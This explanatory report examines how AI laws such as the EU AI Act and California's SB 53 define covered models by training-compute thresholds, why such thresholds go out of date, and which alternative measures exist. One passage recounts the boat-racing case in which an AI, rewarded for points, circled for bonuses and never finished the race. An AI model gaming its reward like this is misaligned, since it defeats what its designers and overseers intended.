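# Adaptive definitions in AI regulation: how the set of covered models is kept up to date

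## What a covered-model definition does

A covered-model definition is the clause in an AI law that determines which models, called covered models, the law's duties apply to. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, and California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), usually known as SB 53, both define these models mainly by a threshold on the amount of computation used to train them. "Frontier model" is a looser term for any model among the most advanced of its time, though some statutes, including SB 53, give it a fixed numerical definition.

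The word "AI" alone would be too broad to identify the right group. Schuett (2019) pointed out in *Defining the scope of AI regulations* that it covers systems that play games, predict protein structures and diagnose eye diseases, whose risks have little in common. The term "frontier model" also needs a definition. Bullock, Van Arsdale, Arnold and colleagues (2024) write in *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* that without one, some companies would probably do more than the law requires out of caution, others would unintentionally fall short and face penalties, and the public would be left with litigation and weaker protection.

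A covered-model definition determines which obligations a developer has. The EU sets two thresholds. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally counts as a general-purpose AI model if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The EU AI Act defines general-purpose models as those that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Their providers must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Above 10^25 operations, the Act presumes that the model poses "systemic risk", and the provider must also notify the Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattack. According to the guidelines,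 the Commission enforces these obligations with fines from 2 August 2026.

California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10^26 operations of training compute. According to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill, large developers above the threshold must publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The law also protects employees who report safety violations. Developers below the threshold have none of these duties, but other laws can still apply to them. *What Are Frontier AI Models?* (Sexton, 2026) gives the example of the US Take It Down Act, which punishes people who distribute intimate images without consent but doesn't restrict the underlying tool.

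### Counting the computation

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Most are floating-point operations (calculations on numbers with a fractional part), abbreviated FLOP. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, distinguish this total from a computer's speed, which is measured in FLOP per second. Nvidia's A100 processor performs 312 trillion operations per second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. The two measures are easy to mix up. For example, an entry in *Defining Technologies of our Time* (Cavello, Garcia and Tursman, 2026), a handbook on legal definitions of AI, gives the EU's measure as operations per second rather than total operations.

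For many language models a rule of thumb gives the total:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the word fragments that developers split the training text into. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, a figure that follows from the assumptions in *Compute-Constrained Data Selection* (2024). When a model processes one token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, or two operations. Training then works backwards through the model to find out how each parameter should change, and this backward pass takes about twice as many operations, or four more.

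Take a model with 500 billion parameters and 20 trillion training tokens:

6 × (5 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 6 × 10^25 FLOP

Training a model for six months on about 25,000 A100 processors, running at half their top speed, would take about 6 × 10^25 operations. That is above the EU's threshold of 10^25 but below California's of 10^26, so EU law would presume that the model poses systemic risk, while California law would not count it as a frontier model. Many real models fall between the two thresholds. Sexton, drawing on the research group Epoch AI, reports at least 30 models above 10^25 by June 2025 and only a handful above 10^26.

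The rule is rough but good enough for most developers, because errors of this size matter only close to a threshold. The European Commission accepts any method that is accurate, in the provider's best judgement, to within 30% of the reported figure. In the example, that means a range from 4.2 to 7.8 × 10^25, which still lies between the two thresholds. *Compute-Constrained Data Selection* found that a fuller count for three of Meta's Llama 2 models was 12% to 20% higher than the rule's estimate.

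A much larger error can come from putting the wrong parameter count into the formula. In a "mixture of experts" model, each token passes through only part of the network. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, therefore counts only the parameters that are active for each token. Trinity Large, one of the models it compares, has 400 billion parameters, 13 billion of them active, and was trained on 17 trillion tokens. The paper's estimate is 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP. An outsider who knew only the total of 400 billion parameters would get 4.1 × 10^25 and wrongly place the model above the EU's threshold. The Commission offers the formula only for "dense" models, which use every parameter for every token.

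The law also has to settle which stages of training count toward a model's compute total. Heim and Koessler argued in 2024 for counting only pre-training, the long run on bulk data that gives a model its general abilities, because later fine-tuning usually added around 1% to the total. That argument is weaker now because many recent gains have come from compute that developers use after pre-training, as Miranda Bogen observes in the handbook by Cavello and colleagues. Both the EU and California now count that compute. The EU also counts some data preparation. If a developer generates 100 synthetic examples and trains on the best ten, the compute used to generate all 100 goes into the total.

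### Compute, capability and risk

Legislators use compute as a proxy, a measurable feature that stands in for what they care about. Compute stands in for capability, and capability in turn stands in for risk.

The link between compute and capability rests on scaling laws, the finding that models' prediction errors fall fairly regularly as developers train them with more compute. Lower error tends to go with greater capability. Heim and Koessler give two reasons to expect more capable models to pose greater risks. Many capabilities, such as hacking, can be used for harm as well as good. People also use more capable models more widely and rely on them more, so a failure does more damage.

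Either step can fail without the other. The Commission's guidelines give the example of a model trained with 10^24 operations that can only play chess or only model the weather, which uses plenty of compute but has very little generality. Two equally capable models can also carry quite different risks, depending on how their developers distribute them and how people adopt them. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) lists this among the known shortcomings of compute thresholds. Bullock and colleagues add that definitions built on nested proxies are especially prone to drift from their purpose. They cite Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target, so a developer might aim for a model just under the threshold. Heim and Koessler partly answer this worry by arguing that, with a given architecture and training method, less compute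 generally means a less capable and therefore less risky model.

Definitions still use compute because better measures are not available early enough. A developer can calculate compute from its plans, and the companies that run the data centres can check the figure afterwards. Nobody can test the capabilities of a model that does not exist yet, and risk is harder to measure than capability. Heim and Koessler conclude that compute should serve as an easy initial filter for finding models that deserve a closer look, and that capability tests should then help determine what safeguards the developer needs. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) likewise rejects compute thresholds for deciding whether a risky activity may go ahead.

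A definition is over-inclusive, in Schuett's terms, if it covers cases that do not need regulation given the law's objective, and under-inclusive if it omits cases that it should cover. As long as compute tracks risk only loosely, no single compute threshold avoids both errors, because lowering it to cover more dangerous models also brings in more harmless ones. Bogen notes that SB 53 may miss small models that developers have "distilled" from larger ones. A definition based only on biological training data can also miss a model that runs laboratory experiments.

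Drafters try to correct these errors by adding conditions, and the effect depends on whether the conditions are joined by "or" or by "and". Versions of California's earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, used both. The May 2024 version covered a model if its training took more than 10^26 operations, or if one could reasonably expect it to perform as well as a 2024 model trained with that many operations. The second condition widened the definition to guard against under-inclusion. The final version narrowed the definition by requiring both 10^26 operations and a training cost above $100 million.

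### Who writes the definition

A legislature writes a statutory definition into law, and only the legislature can change it unless it delegates that power. An agency writes a regulatory definition under powers granted by statute. Bullock and colleagues describe the trade-off between the two in the United States. Passing a statute is slow and politically difficult, but a statute has more democratic legitimacy and is harder to overturn in court. An agency usually knows the subject better and can revise its text faster, but it generally cannot override a statute.

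Many laws put a broad definition in the statute and leave a detailed one to the agency. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 had the same two layers, though it was not a statute. It described "dual-use foundation models" by the dangerous tasks they might perform, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons. It told the Department of Commerce to set the technical conditions for the order's reporting duties and to update them regularly. Until the department did so, a threshold of 10^26 operations applied to general-purpose models. The next administration revoked the order in January 2025.

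### Three ways in which coverage changes

Suppose California wanted its law to cover the example model, which was trained with 6 × 10^25 FLOP. If nobody retrains the model, the state would have to change its legal definition of a covered model.

The most obvious way to bring more models under a law is to rewrite its definition. If California lowered its compute threshold to 5 × 10^25, its law would cover every foundation model above it. A legislature can always make such a change, but an agency needs an updating power, meaning legal authority to change all or part of a definition without a new statute. The European Commission has this power over the EU's 10^25 threshold, which it can change through delegated acts. These amend non-essential parts of a law, and the European Parliament or the Council can object to them.

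Coverage can also change while the text stays the same, if the definition refers to something that changes over time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) quotes such a definition from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, which defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that outperforms all others "that have been widely deployed for at least 12 months". A model drops out once a better one has been in wide use for a year. Coverage under SB 1047's cost condition would have changed with the market price of cloud computing. The AI Act ties "high-impact capabilities" to the most advanced models, and the Commission says it does not read this as a fixed level.

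The last possibility is designation, a decision that brings one named model under the rules whether or not it crosses the general threshold. The Commission can do this, but Sexton finds no explicit equivalent in California's law or in New York's RAISE Act, which also uses a threshold of 10^26.

For developers, these routes differ most in how much warning they give. A revised numerical threshold applies to everyone and can come with a start date. With a moving reference, a developer can't tell from its own records alone whether its model is covered, because the answer may depend on what competitors release or what cloud computing costs that year. A regulator can also designate a single company's model after it is already on the market. In the EU, a provider whose model the Commission designates for its capabilities takes on the extra duties when it learns of the decision.

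### Certainty and change

Developers need to know in advance whether a law will cover their model, and regulators need to be able to change which models it covers. The Commission expects providers to estimate their training compute before the main training run starts, and to notify it if the estimate crosses the threshold. A company therefore has to work out its legal position while it can still change its plans. But *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* warns that compute thresholds may need very frequent updates because training methods improve so quickly.

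Schuett lists precision and flexibility among the requirements for a legal definition. He derives precision from binding legal principles and flexibility from good legislative practice. The EU's Court of Justice, for example, has held that individuals "must be able to ascertain unequivocally what their rights and obligations are", and the US vagueness doctrine has similar implications. If he is right, a court may strike down a vague definition, while an outdated one can stay in force even though it no longer covers the intended models. This gives drafters a reason to write a specific number into the law and provide flexibility through a power to revise it.

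Guidance can also provide some flexibility. The EU's 10^23 threshold is in the Commission's guidelines, not in the Act. The guidelines don't bind developers, but in them the Commission explains how it will enforce the law. Stan Adams, in the same handbook as Bogen, argues that guidance is far easier to revise than the Act but gives companies less certainty, and that it will probably still lag slightly behind the newest models.

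A delay between announcing a new threshold and applying it would ease part of the conflict. A developer could finish a planned training run under the old threshold, and the regulator could still tighten the rule for later runs. But a dangerous model that appears during the delay would stay outside the law unless somebody has the power to designate it.

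## How fixed thresholds go out of date

A compute threshold in a statute stays fixed while developers change how they train models. They use more computation every year, so more models exceed the threshold. They also learn to get the same performance from less computation, so a model with worrying abilities can stay below the threshold. The law can therefore become both over-inclusive and under-inclusive.

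### More models above the threshold

The threshold of 10^26 operations comes from President Biden's 2023 executive order, issued when no model on the market had reached it. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) forecasts about 30 notable models above that level by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030.

The forecast first estimates the compute of the largest training run in each future year from the developer's hardware spending, the operations per second each dollar buys, and the length of the run. In the median scenario, this compute grows 4.6-fold each year. Epoch AI then assumes that the compute of other models will be distributed below the largest run roughly as it was from 2010 to 2024, with a few models close to it and many far below. It also assumes that the number of notable models released each year will keep growing by 18%. A simulation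 draws that many models from the distribution and counts those above the threshold.

The forecast is quite uncertain. In a conservative scenario, in which spending on the largest cluster levels off at $30 billion, the number of models above 10^26 FLOP reaches about 10 by 2027 and 61 by 2030. In an aggressive scenario with a $1 trillion cluster, it reaches about 80 and then 528. But the number grows quickly in every scenario, and by 2030, 10^26 FLOP would be an average amount of compute for a notable model. A higher threshold would only delay this. In the median forecast, models above 10^27 FLOP appear about a year later, and there are still more than 100 by 2030.

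These figures include only publicly known, notable models, and they count a base model and its later variants as one. For example, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model built from it, count as one model. A law that treated each variant as a separate model would cover more models.

The forecast is hard to check against actual releases. Epoch AI estimates that only two of the 33 models on its mid-2025 list exceeded 10^26: xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at 1.5 × 10^26. The Claude estimate is speculative, with a likely range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26, so that model may not have crossed the threshold. In September 2026, Epoch AI listed xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26. That brings the number of publicly identified models above the threshold to two or three, compared with the ten forecast by the start of 2026.

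The shortfall may be real, but it may also reflect how little developers publish. Eight of the 33 models on the list have no numerical estimate, and Epoch AI could not rule out that another 22 were above 10^25. Epoch AI considers its "confident" estimates accurate only to within a factor of three and its "likely" ones to within a factor of ten, which is also the ratio between California's threshold and the EU's. A regulator that receives notifications from developers could count much more accurately than an outsider can.

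Maldonado, in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, argues that covering too many models imposes a "compliance tax" on developers whose models pose no catastrophic risk and blurs the line between an exceptional category and ordinary AI. In California, the burden is lighter than a count of 200 covered models would suggest, because SB 53 applies its strictest rules only to developers with at least $500 million in revenue. A company with several covered models can presumably also reuse much of its compliance work. Epoch AI's forecast counts models rather than companies, and Epoch lists the number of developers as a question for future work.

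### The same capability for less compute

Algorithmic efficiency is the amount of capability that a developer gets from a given amount of training compute. If a new method achieves the same result with a third of the operations, a run of 10^25 FLOP can do what used to take 3 × 10^25. Researchers call the larger figure "effective compute". Legal thresholds normally count the operations a developer performed, so a model's effective compute can rise without bringing the model closer to the threshold.

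The standard estimate of how fast efficiency improves comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). They analysed over 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023, on two collections of text commonly used to test prediction. The compute required for a given score halved about every 8 months, a reduction of a little under 3x a year. Their 95% interval is 5 to 14 months, or a reduction of about 5.3x to 1.8x a year.

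Some other approaches give similar figures. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate of 3.22x a year (90% interval 1.54x to 6.75x), based on the falling price of running openly released models, adjusted for cheaper hardware. In 2025, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, guessed about 4x a year, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*.

Work on newer models tends to give faster rates. One difficulty with measuring them is that models soon get nearly everything right on any one test, so researchers need a way to compare results across tests. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models and 38 tests on a common scale with the formula

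score = σ(α × (C − D))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty, α describes how sharply scores rise with capability on that test, and σ is an S-shaped function that keeps the score between 0% and 100%. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty scores 50%. Putting capability on one scale makes it possible to compare how much compute developers needed to reach a given capability in different years. The paper estimates that this amount falls by about 6x a year, with a range of 1x to 50x. A more direct method in the same paper gives a median of about 10x and an even wider range.

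The highest figures come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI. "Catch-up" progress means reaching a capability level that another developer has already reached, which is easier than reaching it first. For each of several levels, he identified the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model, then measured how fast the required compute fell. The median across levels was 16x a year, and an average weighted by his own judgement was about 60x. He forecast 20x for the following year, with an 80% interval of 2x to 200x.

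A commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* thought its estimate was too high, partly because developers increasingly tune newer models to do well on tests and because test questions leak into training data. The commenter added that newer models more often have reasoning training and may use more compute when they answer. The researcher accepted test tuning and leaked questions as important limitations but questioned the last point, since a better training method is a form of algorithmic progress.

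The differences between these rates matter a great deal for a legislature. If the compute required falls by a factor of r each year, it takes 1 / log10(r) years to fall tenfold. The table applies this formula to a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today.

| Yearly reduction | Time for a tenfold fall | Compute needed after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 3x | 2.1 years | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| 6x | 1.3 years | 2.8 × 10^24 |
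| 16x | 0.8 years | 3.9 × 10^23 |
| 60x | 0.6 years | 2.8 × 10^22 |

If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 each year, a capability that only the largest models covered by California's law have today could be reproduced in two years with just over the EU's threshold of compute. If it falls by a factor of 60 each year, a developer could by then reproduce the capability with less than 10^23 operations, the level at which the Commission normally starts to treat a model as general-purpose.

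Basing a schedule of annual reductions on a single row of the table would be a mistake because the estimates are so uncertain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of 10x a year, with an 80% interval of 2x to 50x, and its author admits that the estimate might change from day to day. Outsiders often don't know how much compute a developer used, and a trend line may rest on only a handful of models. Many studies also assume that all companies have equally good methods at any given time. One critic calculated that dropping this assumption could reduce the growth rate in a paper by the same Epoch AI author by a factor of up to nine.

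The measured rate of efficiency gains also depends on which capability is chosen. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* notes that gains look small for an easy target, because early models could reach it with a modest increase in compute, and enormous for a hard one, because early methods might never have reached it at any realistic scale. A legislature worried that models could help with biological weapons would want the rate for that ability, for which an average over general tests may be a poor guide.

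Gains in algorithmic efficiency may also come in jumps. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared an older type of language model, the LSTM, with the transformer that replaced it. The switch accounted for 72% of the measured gains, on a logarithmic scale, at 2023 levels of compute. Most of the rest came from a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Both changes helped much more in large training runs than in small ones. According to Epoch AI, the total gain over the LSTM was 6.3x at 10^15 FLOP, 26x at 3 × 10^16, and over 20,000x when extrapolated to 10^23. The last figure is uncertain because it lies five orders of magnitude beyond the experiments. But if the pattern holds, efficiency could stay nearly flat for years and then rise fast enough to make a threshold outdated, and developers with little compute would gain less than the average.

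### Why both errors occur together

Suppose a legislature sets its threshold at 10^26 FLOP because the largest training run that year uses that much compute and a worrying capability first appears at that scale. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of leading language models has grown about 5x a year since 2020. At that rate, the largest run two years later would use 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP, or 25 times the threshold. If training also became 3x more efficient each year, a model with the worrying capability would by then take only 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train, about a ninth of the threshold.

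So the law now misses models with the capabilities that worried the legislature and covers a growing number of models well behind the leading ones. Epoch AI concludes that regulators must either handle many more models or raise the threshold over time. *The Closing Window* (2026), which examines governments' ability to restrain dangerous AI, concludes that they must lower the threshold. It adds that if a single consumer graphics card were ever enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model, governing AI through compute would probably become infeasible.

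The disagreement is partly about what the law is for. A competent developer will get a better model from 10^26 FLOP in 2030 than in 2025. If the law is meant to cover models above a fixed level of danger, most of those 200 models may belong under it, and the forecast shows the regulator's workload growing. If it is meant to cover the most advanced models of the day, because nobody yet knows what they can do, most of the 200 shouldn't be covered. A legislature that hasn't chosen between these aims can't tell from the number of covered models whether its threshold is too low.

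### Capability that training compute does not measure

A regulator could in principle handle steady growth and efficiency gains by revising the threshold regularly. It is harder to handle methods that let two models with the same date and training compute differ widely in ability.

In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, an early language model that kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with about 3% of the training compute. Someone still has to train the large model first, but once it exists, another developer may be able to come close to its capabilities with far less compute than the threshold. New York's RAISE Act originally covered distilled models explicitly. According to Maldonado, the state dropped that provision in March 2026 when it adopted California's wording.

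Reinforcement learning after pretraining also weakens the link between pretraining compute and capability. The developer gives a pretrained model many problems and strengthens the behaviour that leads to good answers. Companies use this method to produce "reasoning" models, which work through a problem before they reply. Each earlier GPT model had used roughly a hundred times the pretraining compute of the one before, so on that trend GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP. OpenAI instead used less pretraining compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, according to *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article on the AI news site Transformer. For a while, reasoning training gave improvements comparable to those from more pretraining, at a small fraction of the cost.

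The EU and California partly address this by counting the later training toward the total, but they count every operation equally. If reinforcement learning adds more capability per operation than pretraining does, two models with the same total can differ in capability depending on how their developers divided the compute between the two kinds of training.

Inference is the computation a model performs when someone uses it. A user can have the model reason for longer, or generate many answers and keep the best. *Beyond Training* (2026) estimates that a capability which takes 10^26 training operations when a model answers in a single pass may take only 10^24 when the system uses these methods. Neither the EU's threshold nor the one in Biden's executive order counted inference. The same paper describes an analysis by Pistillo and Villalobos, who list heavy use of inference among four ways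 to reach frontier capabilities while staying below a threshold. The others are fine-tuning a smaller pretrained model, reusing parts of existing models and expanding an existing one.

The law has a problem with timing as well as quantity. The developer can state its training compute before release, but customers decide afterwards how much inference to buy, and they may choose a different amount for every task.

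Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, argues that regulators had come to rely on side effects of large-scale pretraining. Pretraining needed so many chips and so much energy that only a few companies could do it. Those companies were easy to find, and scaling laws gave a rough forecast of what their next models could do. If progress comes from other methods, regulators may face more developers using more varied approaches, with less warning of what new models can do. Caputo makes the argument conditional because researchers disagreed about whether pretraining had reached its limits.

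### Larger runs still predict capability

Defenders of compute thresholds can accept most of this and still support the measure. Ho and colleagues found in 2024 that growth in compute had improved language models even more than better algorithms had. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* ranks training compute above parameter count, dataset size and the other available technical inputs because it tracks performance most closely and is hard to manipulate. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* defends a compute threshold as a first filter, which does not need to be precise, and Heim and Koessler do the same.

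Epoch AI has tested how closely test scores track training compute. When a company doesn't publish a model's training compute, the group estimates it from the model's test scores. It checked this method on models whose true figures it knew, leaving out each in turn, and the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. That is fairly accurate for a quantity that spans many orders of magnitude, but not accurate enough to decide cases near a threshold. For Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B, the method gave 1.5 × 10^25, which is above the EU's threshold, while the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24, which is below it.

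But Epoch AI had to restrict the method to get this accuracy. It compared only models with roughly modern efficiency and excluded reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, because their scores may relate to training compute differently. So the test supports using compute to rank models of similar age and design. It doesn't show that 10^26 operations will indicate the same capability in 2030 as in 2025, which a fixed statutory threshold depends on.

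There is also a good case that large pretraining runs will return. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that OpenAI would have had to use around half its chips for three months to do a run of 10^27 FLOP, and he didn't expect anyone to complete one until 2027. On this account, companies paused because they lacked hardware and had cheaper options, but those options were already becoming more expensive. According to Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, the largest models of 2030 could feasibly use 1,000 times the compute of the largest models at the time of writing. If that happens, the largest runs will probably still deserve the closest scrutiny. But a fixed threshold would still miss capable models below it, and the leading models would move further above any number that a legislature sets now.

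### The precedent of supercomputer export controls

The United States has long experience with a legal threshold for computing power. During the Cold War and afterwards, it required exporters to get a licence before selling powerful computers to certain countries, for fear that buyers would use them to design nuclear weapons or break codes. From 1991 the government measured a computer's power in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS).

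This was a measure of speed, unlike the total operations in AI laws. Officials calculated it from the machine's specifications. They took the rate at which each processor could perform operations and multiplied it by an adjustment for word length, the number of bits that it handled at once:

adjustment = 1/3 + (word length / 96)

The rules counted a 64-bit operation in full and a 32-bit operation as two thirds. For machines with several processors, they added up the processors' performance figures, with a discount for the efficiency lost when processors run together.

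The government raised its definition of a supercomputer from 195 to 1,500 MTOPS in 1994. In January 1996 it divided the world into tiers, with separate thresholds for military and civilian buyers in a group of countries that included China, Russia, India and Pakistan. It then had to revise those thresholds repeatedly. The later dates in the table are announcement dates.

| Date | Military buyers (MTOPS) | Civilian buyers (MTOPS) |
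|---|---|---|
| January 1996 | 2,000 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 6,500 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 12,500 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 |

The threshold for military buyers rose 95-fold in six years. Each revision was a response to faster processors, which had brought ordinary business machines up to speeds that only specialised supercomputers had reached not long before. In 1999, Apple used the controls to advertise its Power Mac G4, a desktop computer fast enough to fall under them.

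Procedural requirements made the delays worse. In 1997 Congress required exporters to notify the government before selling machines above 2,000 MTOPS to the same group of countries. The President could raise that level only after sending Congress a justification and waiting 180 days. Processors improved noticeably in half a year, so a new level could be out of date by the time it took effect.

Revising the threshold faster would not have stopped buyers from connecting many cheap machines into a cluster. Each machine might be legal to export without a licence, even though the cluster could do work that the government wanted to prevent. The General Accounting Office, which audited the government for Congress, concluded in December 2000 that the controls on individual machines were ineffective for this reason. MTOPS was also a theoretical peak that reflected little of how quickly processors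 could exchange data, which often determines whether a large machine is useful for a scientific problem.

In April 2006 the Commerce Department replaced MTOPS with Adjusted Peak Performance, which counted only floating-point operations on numbers of at least 64 bits, the kind most relevant to scientific simulation. It multiplied the rate by 0.9 for vector processors and by 0.3 for others. Vector processors apply one instruction to many numbers and were typical of purpose-built supercomputers, so the new measure separated specialised machines from commodity hardware better than MTOPS had. The new threshold was 0.75 weighted teraflops, and the department later had to raise it several times too. Clusters remained a problem for any rule that applied to machines individually.

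The comparison with AI isn't exact, because pressure on the export thresholds was almost all upward, whereas efficiency gains in AI also create pressure to lower the threshold. But clusters made MTOPS a less reliable measure of capability in a similar way to how distillation and inference make training compute less reliable. In both cases, people can assemble the capability outside the object that the law measures, and raising or lowering the threshold doesn't prevent this.

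A regulator therefore needs to know whether only the threshold is out of date or the measure itself has stopped working. If training compute still ranks current models roughly by capability, changing the threshold may be enough. If capable models appear at every level of compute, the regulator needs a different measure and the legal power to adopt one. The final version of SB 1047, a vetoed California bill, would have let a state agency set new compute thresholds from 2027, but replacing compute with another measure would have required a new statute.

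## What a definition can measure, and which definitions adjust themselves

A legislature that no longer trusts training compute can instead define covered models by what they cost to train, how much their developers earn or spend, or how well they do in tests. It can also use experts' judgments of how dangerous the models are, how well regulators already understand them, or how many people use them. Nearly all of these measures are proxies too, and they fail in different ways.

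*The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article from the think tank Institute for Law & AI, applies the AI safety term "misspecification" to laws whose proxies no longer serve their purpose. AI researchers use the term when designers choose a measure that is easy to record but doesn't match their aim. In 2016, for example, researchers at OpenAI trained an AI on a boat-racing game by rewarding it for scoring points, which they assumed would make it race. Instead it drove in circles to collect the same bonuses, crashed into other boats and never finished the course.

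Its basic example comes from the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart, who imagined a rule against vehicles in a park. The rule pointlessly bans electric cars if its purpose is to protect visitors from diesel fumes, and it misses a loudspeaker that somebody carries in if its purpose is to keep out loud music. A proxy can be worth these errors when it is easier to apply. A speed limit of 55 is far easier for drivers to follow and for the police to enforce than an instruction to drive safely, even though some people drive safely at 60 and dangerously at 50.

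Definitions written in words can fail too, not only numerical ones. In 1992 the US Congress passed the Audio Home Recording Act, which required royalties on equipment for making digital copies of music. The Act's definition of a digital recording left out anything stored on a computer hard drive. When the record industry sued the maker of an early MP3 player, the court found that the Act didn't apply. It was obsolete less than six years after Congress passed it. Nevada's 2011 definition of a self-driving car was instead too broad. It technically included ordinary new cars with automatic collision avoidance, and the legislature had to repeal the law and write another.

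### Comparing the elements

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* lists three criteria for judging a measure: when the figure becomes available, how hard it is to measure, and whether outsiders can verify it. Arnold and Bernardo (2025) add four more in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, their comments on a draft of the report: how closely the measure tracks risk, how hard it is to evade, how clearly companies can tell whether the law covers them, and how well the measure works as conditions change. The table applies the most practical of these criteria to seven elements.

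| Element | When the figure is available | Who can check it | How a developer could game it | How it ages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training, as an estimate | Data-centre companies | Distil a larger model or rely on inference | More models cross the threshold while capable ones stay below it |
| Training cost | Before training, as an estimate | Auditors | Choose favourable prices | Falls for the same amount of compute |
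| Developer's revenue or spending | From yearly accounts and budgets | Auditors | Split the company | Slowly, as the industry grows |
| Measured capability | After training | Outside testers with access to the model | Avoid looking for dangerous abilities | Tests become too easy |
| Assessed risk | After training, often after release | Experts, who may disagree | Present favourable evidence | Changes with safeguards and uses |
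| Regulators' familiarity | When the regulator classifies the model | The regulator | Present a new model as a version of an old one | Adjusts as regulators learn |
| Number of users | After release | Companies that host or distribute models | Spread users over several products | Rises as AI becomes more common |

Training compute can be measured early, but it is getting harder to define. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, list cases that a law would have to settle. A training run may fail halfway and restart from a saved copy, so the developer repeats some of the computation. A future model may keep learning while customers use it, which would blur the difference between training and use. A covered model may help discover a much more efficient design, which the developer may then use to train a new model below the threshold. US states could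 settle these cases differently, so a model might fall under one state's law and not another's, even if both used the same compute threshold.

Training cost has most of the same strengths, since developers budget for it in advance. But it depends on prices, and a company that owns its data centres pays a different amount from one that rents. A law can avoid this problem by using market prices instead of the developer's own bills. New York's RAISE Act originally had a $100 million floor for compute costs. According to Maldonado, the state removed it in March 2026.

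A company's revenue is easier to establish because accountants already calculate it. The $500 million revenue test for SB 53's strictest duties includes affiliates' revenue (California Department of Technology, *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*), so a company can't escape those duties by moving its AI work into a small subsidiary. The legislature first set the figure at $100 million, then raised it in response to opponents, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025). But revenue is a weak guide to what a young AI company can build, because investors may give it billions to spend on training before it has earned $500 million.

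Capability is much closer to the law's purpose than money or compute, and outsiders can repeat a test to check the result. But the results arrive only after training, too late for any duty that applies to the training itself. Ball and Ramakrishnan also warn that if a company comes under the law only when its model shows a dangerous ability, it has a reason not to look for one. The public currently depends on these companies for most of what it knows about such abilities, so a capability-based definition could leave everyone less informed.

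A definition based directly on risk could exclude a highly capable model that experts had shown to be harmless. But it would be the hardest kind of definition to apply, because the science of safety testing is young. President Biden's executive order named dangerous tasks instead of setting a level of risk. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* describes the order's definition as a capability threshold combined with a risk threshold.

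User numbers make sense as a measure for harms that grow with use. The EU's Digital Services Act places extra duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and the AI Act treats 10,000 registered business users as one sign of a model's reach. The developer of an openly released model often doesn't know how many people use it, so *The California Report* suggests that sites hosting such models could report downloads instead. But user counts are a poor measure of the risk of a biological attack, because a single malicious user can be enough to carry one out.

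Verification matters for every element of a definition. *The California Report* points to an earlier New York law on AI as a warning about "null compliance". If companies alone decide whether a law applies to them, outsiders can't tell an exempt company from one that is ignoring the law.

The same report recommends starting from the law's aim when choosing a measure. A legislature that wants to protect start-ups can use revenue or head count, one that wants to prevent misuse can use capability tests, and one that fears disruption from widespread dependence on a model can count users. No single measure suits all three aims, which is one reason drafters combine measures.

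### How "and" and "or" change coverage

Two versions of California's vetoed SB 1047 differed in whether a model had to meet one of two tests or both. The version that the state Senate passed in May 2024 covered a model if it either was trained with more than 10^26 operations or had enough training compute that one could reasonably expect it to perform as well on common benchmarks as a 2024 model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The final version required both more than 10^26 operations and a training cost above $100 million, calculated at the average market price of cloud computing when training began. It also covered a model made by fine-tuning a covered model, if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

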